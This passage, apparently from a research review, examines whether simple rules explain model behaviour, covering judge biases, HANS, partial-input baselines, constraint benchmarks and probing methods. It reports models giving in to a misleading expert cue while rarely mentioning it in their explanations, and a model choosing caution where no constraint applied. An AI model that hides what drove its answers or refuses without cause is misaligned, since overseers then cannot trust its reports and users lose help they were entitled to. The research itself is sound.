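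The surrogate had an advantage in these tests because the models' decisions could depend only on the attributes and the wording of the prompt. Freedman and Toni also chose goals and attributes that were open to interpretation, so there were no correct answers. In ordinary text, a decision could depend on far more things, and the fits are much worse.

### Length and position in models that judge text

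Developers often use a language model as a judge by giving it two answers to the same question and asking which is better. Two simple rules appear frequently in research on these judges: "pick the longer answer" and "pick the answer in a certain position".

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected verdicts from three models on about 27,700 pairs of answers, with the answers in random order. They left out questions with an objectively correct answer. The rule "pick the second answer" matched 53% of GPT-5.1's verdicts, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With this many pairs, all three rates are clearly above 50%, but the rule does much better than chance only for Claude. Human votes on the same pairs matched each model's verdicts about 70% of the time, and the models matched each other about 82%.

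In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the bias instead favoured the first answer. Each judge compared the same two answers in both orders. On overall quality, the verdict stayed the same in 70% of comparisons. In 16%, the judge chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 5%, whichever came second. A rule that always picks the first answer predicts both verdicts only in that 16%. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, the rule gets one of the two verdicts right.

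Length is harder to assess because longer answers are often better. *PRIMEAPE* partly controls for this by looking at pairs that human annotators had rated as ties. When the judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish. This figure covers only ties, where quality gives the least guidance, so it doesn't show how well the length rule fits the judges' verdicts in general. Judges also differ in how much they favour length. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11 points more than the human annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less.

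People favour longer answers too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue systems, measured a length bias of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in human judges. A rule that picks the longer answer would therefore partly fit a model judge's choices even if the judge only reproduced human preferences.

A cue can also have a large effect on benchmark results even if it predicts individual verdicts poorly. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a judge to compare medical language models with the versions they were built from. Three of the new models won 59%, 75% and 82% of all comparisons, but only 46%, 60% and 74% of those between answers of similar length. The correlation between length and the judge's preference was only 0.14 to 0.16, so length accounted for 2% to 3% of the variance. The comparison of win rates is weak evidence, because only 6 to 50 questions per model tested had answers of similar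 length.

"Length" can also refer to more than one cue. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), the researchers told two judges to ignore the length of the conversation. Longer interviews then did very slightly worse, but interviews with longer utterances did better, and the second effect was stronger. A researcher who tested only total length might have concluded that the instruction worked completely.

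Combining many cues hasn't produced a good simple rule so far. Wedgwood and colleagues used automatic methods to extract 32 features of the difference between two answers, such as whether one refuses the request, and fitted a logistic regression to each judge's verdicts. They scored it by AUC, which is the chance that the regression gives answer A a higher probability in a random pair where the judge chose A than in one where it chose B, so guessing scores 0.5. Regressions on features extracted without using the verdicts scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Those on features from a small neural network trained to predict the verdicts scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of those 32 features had a description that passed the researchers' checks, compared with 18 for the most readable method. The better-fitting surrogate is therefore a neural network whose features mostly lack a reliable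 description. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also reports a weak fit for a regression predicting a judge's preferences from the length, topic and other features of conversations.

The closest match to a one-cue rule comes from vision-language models used as judges to compare answers about images. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the test items, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers removed items until the more informative answer was wrong in half of those left, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. Always choosing the more informative answer would score 68% on the original items and 50% on the reduced set, very close to the judges' accuracy. But this compares only total scores, and a judge could reach the same totals with different verdicts on individual items.

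### What ordinary outputs leave undecided

Michaelov and colleagues trained three kinds of network (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV) on the same text in the same order. A transformer can access each earlier token directly, while Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the earlier tokens. From the 80th training step onwards, the probabilities from any two of these networks had a correlation of at least 0.93, and the three-heuristic regression behaved much the same for all of them. Because the regression gives similar results for such different networks, it can't show which operations inside a network produce its predictions, or whether the network computes anything like a 5-gram count.

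Fitting a simple rule to a network's ordinary outputs also doesn't show how the network behaves on other inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that some linear classifier agrees with the network on the data early in training; the network itself need not be linear. Their example is a small network trained on points labelled by a linear rule, with some errors added. After a few hundred training steps, the linear rule still predicted the network's answers well, but away from the training points the network's boundary between the two answers was far from a straight line.

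*Judging the Judges* (2026) shows the same weakness in the length rule by altering answers. When the researchers cut an answer short, all five judges they tested usually preferred the complete version, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, so "pick the longer answer" fits every judge well on these pairs. When the researchers instead padded an answer with filler, three of the judges still leaned towards the longer version, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. Tests with only the shortened answers would have made all five judges appear to follow length.

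## Experiments on inputs where the rule and the task disagree

Answers padded with filler are conflict cases for the length rule because they are longer but no better. Researchers test many other rules the same way, by building inputs on which the rule gives the wrong answer and recording whether the network gives the rule's answer or the correct one.

Conflict cases need other inputs for comparison, because a network can get them wrong without following the rule. It may answer yes to everything, which can be checked with ordinary inputs whose correct answer is no. The conflict cases may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the rule. To check this, researchers add similar inputs on which the rule is right. A network that has difficulty with such inputs should make mistakes on both sets, while one that follows the rule should be right on nearly all the added inputs and wrong on nearly all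 the conflict cases.

### The HANS test set

McCoy and colleagues named their 30,000 new sentence pairs HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI (natural language inference) Systems. The set covers word overlap and two narrower heuristics. The table gives a conflict case for each, along with BERT's accuracy.

| Heuristic | Says yes if B is | Conflict case | BERT when yes is correct | BERT when no is correct |
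|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from A | A: The doctor was paid by the actor. B: The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in A | A: The doctor near the actor danced. B: The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of A | A: If the artist slept, the actor ran. B: The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

The heuristics are nested, because a complete grammatical unit of A is a run of words in A, and a run of words in A contains only A's words. McCoy and colleagues put each pair in the narrowest group that fits, so the lexical overlap group contains only pairs in which B's words are separated or reordered in A.

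For each heuristic, they wrote five templates on which it is right and five on which it is wrong, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in almost any combination. Otherwise, if the second sentence were "The book read the student", a network could have answered no because books don't read, without comparing it with the first sentence. For templates that depend on how a verb can be used, they kept only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant pattern in MNLI's training pairs.

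Three older networks did even worse than BERT overall, with no more than 11% accuracy on any group of conflict cases. One of them has no access to word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors".

HANS is also harder for people than MNLI is. The 95 crowd workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept were right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for crowd workers in an earlier study of MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The crowd workers did about equally well when the correct answer was yes (75%) and when it was no (77%), so general difficulty doesn't explain why nearly all of BERT's errors are on examples where the correct answer is no.

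BERT's accuracy varied widely between the templates that make up its averages. It was right on 39% of conflict cases like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that swap subject and object. It was right about half the time on cases like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", but never when the second sentence was the main clause, "The professors recommended the doctor". A network that only followed the three heuristics would have scored zero on all of these templates.

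To test whether BERT could do better, McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, none of which appeared in the test. It then scored 100% in all six groups, so the original failure came largely from the training data. Of the 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in sentence A that B lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle these pairs by learning to answer no when it sees such a negation, while still using overlap everywhere else.

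### Later networks on HANS

The overlap rule fits some copies of BERT better than others. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI that differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the random batching of training examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but from 0% to 66.2% on subject-object swaps. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of these copies as using grammar with some success and the rest as behaving much as if the words had no order. A rule that fits one trained network well may therefore not fit another with the same design and training data and a similar test score.

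BERT still tends to fail on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% accuracy on the cases where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer. The paper's method, which searches for likely shortcuts and trains the network to depend on them less, raised accuracy on these cases to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs.

Networks can also move away from the overlap rule without getting better at the task. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline networks answered yes to 94.7% of HANS pairs. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the text shifted the answers strongly towards no but didn't improve performance on HANS.

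*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models, most of them from 2023, on parts of HANS. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs and on each heuristic's conflict cases. Some prompts included three solved examples from MNLI.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Ordinary pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
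| GPT-4 | none | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | none | 76.2 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | three | 61.7 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | three | 57.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | three | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 clearly didn't follow the overlap rule, since it got every lexical overlap conflict case right, along with 96.7% of the matching pairs whose correct answer is yes. ChatGLM3 matched all three heuristics perfectly, but the simplest explanation is that it said yes to almost everything. It scored 35.6% on the ordinary pairs, where three labels (implied, contradicted or neither) are equally common and always answering "implied" would score 33%.

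The prompt affected the results as much as the model did. Adding three ordinary examples moved Llama 2 from mixed results to near-perfect agreement with the heuristics. When the prompt also had it write out its reasoning, its accuracy on the lexical overlap cases rose from 3.6% to 66.2%. Any report of how well a rule fits a language model therefore has to include the prompt as well as the inputs.

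### Networks given only one of the two sentences

Another suspected shortcut in natural language inference is to ignore the premise (sentence A) and predict the label from the hypothesis (sentence B) alone. In 2018, groups led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak trained networks on only the hypotheses, a method called the hypothesis-only baseline. On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, one such network was 35 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

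The premises in SNLI are image captions. Crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label, and their wording contains clues to the label. For example, "not" is especially common in hypotheses that contradict the premise. Many researchers concluded that networks trained on such data might never learn to reason from the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, objected that a partial-input baseline shows only that a network could ignore the premise. They compared the network to a person learning a task from examples that allow cheating. If researchers hide half of each example, the person has to cheat, but they might learn the task properly from complete examples.

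Two copies of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, were trained on SNLI. The copy given only the hypothesis scored 70%, and the copy given both sentences scored 91%. This shows that the premise helps, but the second copy might still rely on the hypothesis alone whenever the hypothesis contains a strong cue.

To test this, they selected pairs that were easy to label by a shortcut, because either the hypothesis-only network or a simple model based on words and short phrases had labeled them correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis alone. In one pair, the premise has a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis has her riding it in a desert, which is a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A network that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before, so it would mislabel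 every rewritten pair whose original it had labeled correctly.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. The table shows the network's accuracy when it is given both sentences.

| Original label | Now implied | Now neither | Now contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neither | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradicted | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. The simple word-and-phrase model, retested with both sentences, scored 16%, so the edits hadn't introduced obvious new word cues. RoBERTa scored about 75% on another 300 items from a related task with two possible answers. The network was clearly using the premise, even on pairs that it could originally have answered correctly without it.

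But this doesn't show that the network had stopped using the hypothesis cue. Accuracy fell from 91% on ordinary pairs to 73% on edited ones, partly because some labels were doubtful. When one author relabelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended label, agreement was κ = 0.78, or about 85% raw agreement if the three labels are equally common. The 42% is harder to explain this way. The network did well when a contradicted hypothesis became implied, so newly implied pairs aren't hard in general. A hypothesis that sounds like a typical "neither" may still have biased the network toward that answer, although there were only 50 such pairs.

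Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge that the network overcame the cues in many but not all cases. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the work to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that networks given the full input may still rely on the partial-input cue, depending on the task and the data.

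The hypothesis-only baseline is still useful for checking a dataset. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a Hebrew test of natural language inference and includes this check. The check is useful because the researchers created many of the contradictions by editing implied sentences with fixed rules, and those edits could have left patterns that reveal the label without the premise.

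Current models also perform above chance on incomplete inputs. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 kept 36% to 56% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, a harder collection, they kept only 23% to 26%. As with the hypothesis-only baseline, these figures show how much the remaining words reveal about the label, but not whether the models depend on the same cues when the nouns are there.

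### Everyday questions with an unstated constraint

The car wash question is a conflict case for newer language models because the car has to be there, an unstated constraint that overrides the short distance. Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how common such failures are. Its 500 prompts combine four kinds of cue (an option is near, quick or cheap, or has a fitting name) with five kinds of constraint. For example, a shop may not offer the service, or a person on foot may be unable to carry the item.

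Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another model graded the replies. On the 142 basic questions in which the constraint applies, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. The rule "choose what the cue suggests" can therefore account for at most about 16% of these answers. On questions like the car wash, where an object has to be present at the destination, average accuracy was 61.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%, so the rule can account for more of the answers.

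The cue still influences these models. Li and colleagues wrote 19 of the questions in three versions. One question, for example, put a car wash 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue weakened, although the correct answer stayed the same.

They measured this influence more finely in seven models with public weights. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

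s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

for trips to a car wash and trips to a coffee shop. Distance should matter for coffee. For the car wash, a model that applied the constraint would favour driving at every distance, so its curve would be flat and below zero. None of the seven curves was flat. Each fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, but sat lower by a roughly constant amount. Six models favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

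Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but does not determine it. They cite correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves as evidence, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be highly correlated. The absence of a flat curve is better evidence, because it shows that distance affected a decision to which it should have been irrelevant. The models also had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

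To detect models that simply choose the cautious option, Li and colleagues made CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, turns something too heavy to carry into something easy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed it. A model's selectivity is

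S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often it chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and p_R is how often it does so after the edit removes the constraint. A model that ignores the constraint scores 0, even if it always chooses the cautious action. They tested ten models, of which the table shows four.

| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
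| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The raters' score is somewhat flattering, since their agreement also decided which questions to keep.

Three simple rules can be compared as explanations of Claude's choices. Over both versions of the questions, "follow the cue" matches 41% of the choices, "take the cautious action" matches 59%, and "answer correctly" matches 91%. "Answer correctly" is also the best predictor of the three for each of the other nine models. But it predicts none of Claude's errors, while the cautious rule predicts all of them, because Claude never missed a constraint and sometimes applied one that wasn't there. On questions where an object has to be present, the ten models missed the constraint 27% of the time.

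Scoring only the questions with a constraint can also make a useless fix look good. When told to list the necessary conditions first, GPT-5.4 answered 74.8% of HOB prompts correctly all ten times, up from 65.8%, but the same instruction lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. Telling a grading model about the constraint can also cause errors. When Li and colleagues did this, the grading model marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on questions from which they had removed the constraint.

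A model that misses a constraint may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it without using it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) argue in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that the second happens in some cases.

### A sentence that cites an expert

Researchers can also create a conflict by adding a misleading cue to a question. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) did this with 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. It gave small language models each question twice, once as written and once after a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to a domain expert.

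Without the sentence, three of the models chose that option about 22% of the time. Adding the sentence raised this by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65 for Qwen3-8B. The rule "choose what the expert chose" therefore matches roughly 86% to 90% of their answers to the altered questions. For a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the rise was only about 30 points.

The two versions differ only in the added sentence, so the rise is direct evidence that the sentence changes the answers. HANS doesn't provide comparable evidence, because McCoy and colleagues didn't give BERT the same pair with and without the overlap. Eftekharizadeh tried several kinds of misleading cues and chose this one because it changed the most answers, so the size of the effect isn't typical. Following this cue is also reasonable, since an expert's conclusion is usually good evidence.

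The models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Three of the four did so in at most 1.8% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did in 6.4%. The models wrote these explanations after answering, with a limit of 48 tokens, and a few explanations broke off just before they would have named the expert. The results still show that asking a model is not enough to find out which rule it follows.

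A model could leave the expert out of its explanation but still rely on the cue internally to produce it, so Eftekharizadeh ran three kinds of test on the activations while the models produced their explanations.

- **Removing components.** He looked for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation. The result was too weak to meet the standard he had set in advance.
- **Transferring activations.** He copied activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produced the explanation. This moved the measured output by 0.194 when the copied activations came from a prompt with the same cue, and by 0.189 when the cue had named a different option. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting foreign activations, whatever cue they carried.
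- **Editing a direction.** He found a pattern in the activations that identified the option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 in the three main models. Erasing it had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, at about 0.3% of the effect of actually changing the cue. A pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of even that.

Llama-3.2-1B passed one version of the last test, but the edit to the cue pattern was about three to twelve times as large as the edits used for comparison, which could account for the difference. The tests therefore didn't establish that the explanations draw on the cue, but they didn't rule it out either, because the cue could act through parts of the network that Eftekharizadeh didn't test. They also provide little evidence about the decision itself, since they concern the explanation that follows it. The evidence that the cue drives the answers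 comes from comparing answers given with and without the cue.

### What a failure or a pass leaves open

Conflict cases often differ from ordinary inputs in more than the cue the rule relies on. Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that treats negation as a sign of contradiction by adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to sentence B. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when they repeated phrases such as "and red is red", which contain no negation. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeated phrases made longer additions and appeared in various places, but it suggests that much of the first fall may have come from the odd wording.

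Unusual inputs can also change which answer a model gives by default. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 38% of ordinary MNLI pairs and to 65% of those without nouns. Correcting for this reduced the measured accuracy loss from 28 to 21 points. Small edits like those in CORE-100 reduce the problem. In HOB, the versions with and without the constraint differ by an average of ten words.

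A model can also fail because it follows a different rule than the one the researchers had in mind. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on most of the HANS templates, leaving out a few at a time. In one template, a passive sentence implies the sentence paired with it, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". In a second template, the passive sentence doesn't imply its pair. When the training data included only one of these two templates, BERT got every pair from the other wrong. It had apparently learned to give passive sentences whichever answer they had in training. Someone who saw only its yes answers to the second template would probably have blamed word overlap.

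Passing the conflict cases is evidence only against the rule that those cases contradict. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the car wash question that Li and colleagues used for their distance curves. But its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. When it could write a full reply to HOB's questions about objects that have to be present, it was right only 31.7% of the time.

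The retrained BERT shows the same limit. After it scored 100% on HANS, McCoy and colleagues tested it on another set of overlapping sentences, which make comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Where the correct answer is no, retraining had raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

Researchers also have to think of a rule before they can build conflict cases for it. Lee and colleagues note that people often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition, and they hope that studying a network's internals will reveal shortcuts nobody has thought to test.

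## Probing studies: whether the cue is encoded inside

A network can base its decisions on a cue only if its activations carry information about that cue. Probes test for this information. They take little compute to train and often succeed, but a successful probe shows only that a researcher can read the cue from the activations, not that the network uses it.

### How to train and score a linear probe

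Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT encodes word overlap. She collects sentence pairs and labels each one 1 if every word of B occurs in A, and 0 if not. She then runs BERT on each pair and records the activations at one layer, for one token, which gives her a list of numbers, h, for every pair. BERT's own weights don't change. The probe is a separate classifier, usually a logistic regression, that turns the list into a probability:

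p(overlap) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training uses most of the pairs to adjust w and b so that the probe's output matches the labels. The probe's score is its accuracy on the remaining pairs, which she should compare with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer, because a property may be easy to read from one layer but not from another.

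A high score means that some weighted sum of the activations separates inputs that have the property from inputs that don't. The restriction to weighted sums matters because the activations may preserve the sentences almost completely, and anyone can work out word overlap from the sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations lose no information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. The probe's success would then be no evidence of what the network has computed.

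### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language network from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. ELMo can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe has to memorise which tag goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is

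selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-neuron probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it can also learn nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise.

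If that is right, control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) confirmed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A logistic regression learned 48.8% of the random tags from the trained model, but only 35.8% from a copy with randomly reset weights. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the activations identify words clearly rather than that the probe is too powerful.

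The reset copy is also a useful baseline because some of what a probe reads would be there even if the network had learned nothing. The same kind of probe identified the real part of speech 38.8% of the time from the reset copy, compared with 89.6% from the trained model and 12.6% for guessing the most common tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another alternative to accuracy, the number of bits needed to describe the labels to someone who has the activations, and argues that this measure doesn't require researchers to tune the probe for selectivity.

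A control task should target whatever the probe could exploit, which isn't always word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when researchers patched them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained one set of control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, so that the probes could learn only from position. The real probes' AUC was higher than these controls' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

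*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. But a network may encode a property it doesn't need.

### Properties that the task does not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. In one experiment they kept only the MNLI pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense is then the same for every label, so it can't help a network predict the label. Guessing the tense would score 50%, but a probe scored 82.8% on one network trained this way and 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

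Most of this information came from outside the task, through the word embeddings the networks started with, which already reflected how people use each word. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still almost the same whether or not tense could have been useful.

It is hard to be certain what information a network needs to process natural sentences, so the researchers also invented a task whose rule they knew. Each input was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the correct answer was yes if both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter of some strings. They trained a network on 20,000 pairs and used a probe with one hidden layer to detect whether a string contained a "c". They repeated this with four ways of placing the "c".

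| Strings containing "c" | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random half of all strings | 90.3% |
| First strings that begin with "a" | 93.6% |
| All strings that begin with "a" | 91.1% |
| Both strings, whenever the answer is yes | 100% |

The network solved the task perfectly in all four versions, and guessing would have given the probe 50.2% accuracy. When "c" was random, it carried no information about the answer, but the probe still detected it with 90.3% accuracy. When "c" marked every string beginning with "a", the network could have used it instead of checking for "a", but the probe was hardly more accurate. The probe's accuracy therefore couldn't show whether "c" was useful.

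Smaller networks encoded the irrelevant letter less well but did the task just as well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks encode it. Training penalises wrong answers but not keeping unused information. BERT could likewise encode word overlap without using it, so a probe that detected overlap perfectly would not show that BERT's answers on HANS depend on it.

### Removing the property

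Since a network might encode a property without using it, a more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's final-layer activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, then subtracted the part of each activation list that the probe relied on. For a single direction w, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

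h′ = h − (w · h)w

The probe can no longer detect the property in h′, but another probe might still find it in a different direction. So they trained a new probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

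Removing anything may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (e.g. subject) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
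| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (e.g. person) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing that property affected BERT's predictions. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information didn't hurt the predictions at all. Removing detailed part-of-speech tags severely hurt them, although a probe could detect these tags only slightly more accurately.

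That correlation is less informative than it sounds, because it covers only six properties and raw accuracy overstates how well probes do on properties with one very common label, such as types of name. Subtracting the most common label's share from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation with the loss of accuracy to about 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a network can encode something without depending on it, but in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test did not alter.

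### When removal takes too much or too little

Removing grammatical relations from BERT's activations lowered its accuracy from 94% to 7%, but most of that drop would have happened whatever the removed directions encoded. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in each activation list, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12%. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations than it appears.

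Removing a property can also destroy others correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the missing labels back in a separate list of numbers and retrained its output layer. With the detailed part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered from 12% to 93%, so the loss of the tags could account for nearly all the damage. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 74%, so the procedure must have removed other information that the output layer needed.

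Removing too little causes the opposite mistake. Researchers often remove only the one direction their probe found, and take an unchanged output as evidence that the network doesn't need the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a fresh probe after each such removal, in networks that tracked simple quantities such as whether a string so far contained an odd number of 1s. In every case tested, the fresh probe could read the property as well as the original had. In one network, probe accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

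Removing the direction a probe reads may leave the same information elsewhere in the network. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), so a new probe can read the second, and perhaps the network can too. In a pretrained Mamba network, removing one direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, but removing directions until no linear probe worked destroyed nearly all of it. From the first result alone, one might wrongly conclude that the network didn't need the information.

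### Constraints that models encode but do not always apply

Newer models that tell people to walk to the car wash may also encode, but not use, the unstated constraint that the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li et al., August 2026) looked for such constraints inside Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

The study used 100 everyday scenarios, each in several versions. One version had an unstated constraint, another was edited to remove it, and a third stated it outright. At every layer, a linear probe was trained on the activations of the prompt's last token to distinguish prompts with the unstated constraint from those with no constraint. All versions of a scenario were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scenario from training. Probe accuracy rose from 60% at the first layer of Qwen to 94.5% at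 layer 27, and from 56% to 88.0% in GPT-OSS.

The models answered correctly only about 76% of the time when the constraint applied. The probe on Qwen made too few errors to account for all of the model's errors, so Qwen must have answered some prompts wrongly that the probe classified correctly. But the probe may have detected something other than the constraint, because the edits also changed the wording. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words would show how much this mattered.

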